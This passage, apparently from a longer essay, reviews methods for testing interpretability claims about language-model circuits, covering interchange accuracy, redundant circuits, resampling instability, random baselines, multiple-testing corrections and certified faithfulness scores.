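Researchers usually summarise interchange tests as an accuracy, the share of prompt pairs for which the model and the proposed algorithm give the same output after matching swaps. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the algorithm adds numbers and carries a one where necessary. For 17 + 25 it carries a one and gives 42. If we replace that carry with the zero from 30 + 47, it gives 32. If a set of activations encodes the carry, the language model should also output 32 when we make the same swap in those activations. Even at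 the best layer, the most successful method achieved this agreement in only 66 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1 8B and 46 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

The test is most informative when competing hypotheses predict different outputs. For example, one multiple-choice question might have options labelled A to D and the answer B, while the donor question has options labelled W to Z and the answer Z. Swapping in the donor answer's position should produce D, the fourth option, while swapping in its letter should produce Z. On school science questions in Gemma-2 2B, patching the whole vector produced the output predicted for the letter in 100 per cent of cases at the best layer, but the output predicted for the position in only 74 per cent. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for this purpose, increased the position result to 88 per cent.

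The accuracy also depends on how much the researcher swaps. Asiaee compressed a small image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The compressed network agreed with the original in 99 per cent of tests when each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and in 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

Even when a proposed algorithm has high interchange accuracy, an incompatible algorithm may score equally well. A search that is flexible enough may also find an alignment that the network does not use, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random MLP weights.

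### When several circuits pass

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the two-copy system as an identification problem, asking whether the evidence can single out one explanation. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Suppose the input is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ablated copies are set to 0. The empty circuit is wrong with probability p. The circuits with only A, only B, and both are never wrong, so these three tie.

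Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves both A and B as candidates. Swapping the two copies does not change the model, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. More prompts would not distinguish them either.

Interventions on single components resolve the tie. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B does not include A and so predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both copies predicts every result. These interventions are ordinary denoising patches, but here we compare their effects on the model with what each circuit predicts. The completeness test makes a similar comparison and also selects the circuit with both copies.

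Larger systems can require interventions on several components at once. Suppose five components carry copies and any three are enough. A circuit with four of them correctly predicts the effect of setting any single copy to 0 or 1. To reveal the missing copy, we have to set two of the circuit's members to 0 together, which leaves the model with three working copies and the circuit with only two. We can identify this test only because we know how the system works. In a language model, researchers do not know in advance which combinations will distinguish the candidate circuits.

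In 2025 Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean functions. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, several circuits could reproduce the same network without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass interchange tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

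*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a smaller exhaustive test in language models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a question about the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

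Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the neurons' effects were close to additive. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5, and the lead is 2.2. Any five neurons can then change the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it even though no neuron duplicates another. If the lead is 4.2, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead, though Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

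Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can matter without carrying the relevant information. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced its lead on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed from one question to the next. The model needs the neurons' usual output, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

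### Different graphs and different mechanisms

If two searches find different circuits, the model may use different mechanisms, or the searches may have selected different but equivalent connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this using prompts with tokens from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five models, for a total of 75.

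The circuits differed considerably. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap (shared connections divided by connections in either circuit) of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when the band stayed the same.

Connections found for only one band should help less on other bands if they perform a computation specific to that band. In the largest model, adding these connections to those shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

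Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences between circuits do not reflect different computations. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference in six models that used separate components for the two rules. In the Pythia models, their test could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not test for specialisation by position.

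A circuit's success on the other bands rules out strong specialisation, but does not by itself show that there is only one mechanism. In the two-copy system, a search on rare tokens might find A and a search on common tokens might find B, and each would work equally well on both kinds of token despite using a different route. The large core shared by the circuits from different bands is better evidence that they have a mechanism in common.

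### Sampling error and the number of tests

Even when the evidence could in principle identify a single circuit, a study with too few prompts may find a different one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a connection's effect varies across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact patching in GPT-2 small, and often larger than the mean for gradient estimates.

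They then redrew each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the gradient-based search. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72 per cent of their connections. The circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 44 per cent of prompts. Circuits found on newly generated datasets had a higher overlap of 0.790. Resampling is meant to imitate collecting a new dataset of the same size, so the 0.561 figure may overstate the instability.

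Changing the search settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for choosing a later year had 10 and 28 connections but shared only three. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so circuit error gives little reason to prefer either. Two circuits for the indirect object task shared just one connection, but this result is less informative because every circuit for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so none was a good account of the behaviour.

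Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They distinguish instability from a lack of identification. More prompts can reduce instability, but in the two-copy system even unlimited prompts would leave the three circuits tied.

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes tests that compare it with scores from a reference set of other circuits. With B random circuits, the p-value is

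p = (1 + number of random circuits that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, each of the 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections, which gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01. But random connections are easy to beat because they need not form a route from input to output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends harder comparisons, such as repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. It applied this test to classifiers that detect sentiment from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Classifiers at every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of a BERT with random weights.

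Searching through many connections produces false links by chance. Pythia-410M has 80,581 connections between components, even without separating positions. Testing each at the 5 per cent level would select about 4,000 if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000006. By the formula above, reaching that level would take about 1.6 million random comparisons per connection.

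A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those reported. At a rate of 5 per cent, a graph of 400 links would contain 20 false ones on average. A researcher can also choose the graph using one set of prompts and test it once, as a whole, on another. This test needs no correction for the number of links searched, though it does not validate each link individually.

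The held-out prompts should differ from the first set in the ways the claim covers. Mueller and colleagues' private test set for the indirect object task contains names and objects absent from the public data. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also changes the form of the sentence. A GPT-2 circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on sentences of that kind, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences that mentioned three people. This circuit kept only 5 per cent of the connections, and its faithfulness was low even on the kind of sentence used to find it. A circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary ones, so searching on the same kind of prompt as the test does not always give the best circuit.

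### Certifying a score

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses wider intervals than usual to allow for repeated checks. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple ordinary interval extends √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) on either side of the mean, where n is the number of tests and δ is the permitted chance of error. Asiaee allows for a check after every test by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at test n. These smaller chances add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests.

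With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the ordinary interval extends 0.030 on either side. Allowing for repeated checks widens this margin to 0.070. Asiaee also uses a method that accounts for how much the scores vary, which reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits in the indirect object task. One circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. Certifying that its true average was at least 0.90 took 102 tests with this method, compared with 1,875 with the simpler one. When a researcher scans K candidate circuits and reports the best, Asiaee recommends using δ/K for each.

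A circuit of three heads recovered 0.964 and reached the same certificate after 110 tests. Both certificates can be correct without showing which circuit is complete or whether either describes the mechanism. The score counts any recovery above 1 as 1, so it cannot distinguish circuits that overshoot the clean run from those that match it. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

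### From a test result to a claim about the mechanism

An experiment can show that ablating a circuit changes the answer on the tested prompts. Calling that circuit "the mechanism" also implies that it is necessary, that no different circuit explains the results equally well, and often that it works on other prompts. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often go from the experimental result to this stronger claim without further evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the method supported. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may only reflect the habits of the field.

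Joshi and colleagues treat a component's necessity for a particular prompt as a counterfactual claim that ordinary interventions do not establish. This seems too strict for a deterministic network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component and see whether the answer changes. The researcher still has to specify what replaces the component and what happens to the rest of the model. Even so, necessity for one prompt is easier to establish than uniqueness or generalisation to new prompts.

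Some researchers would rather judge a circuit by its practical use. Joshi and colleagues report that Nanda and others argued in 2025 for choosing measurable tasks where success would advance a larger goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. Researchers then don't have to decide which of several equivalent circuits is the true one. If a circuit reliably predicts when a model will fail, a monitoring team may not need to know whether another circuit would predict it equally well.

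Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the chosen task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail in the intended use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as the aim but still calls for comparisons with random networks and estimates of uncertainty.

Differences between equally faithful circuits can also matter in practice. In the two-copy system, someone who wants a smaller model for the same task can keep A and discard B. But disabling A will not stop the behaviour, because B still produces the answer. This problem cannot be detected from A's perfect faithfulness score.
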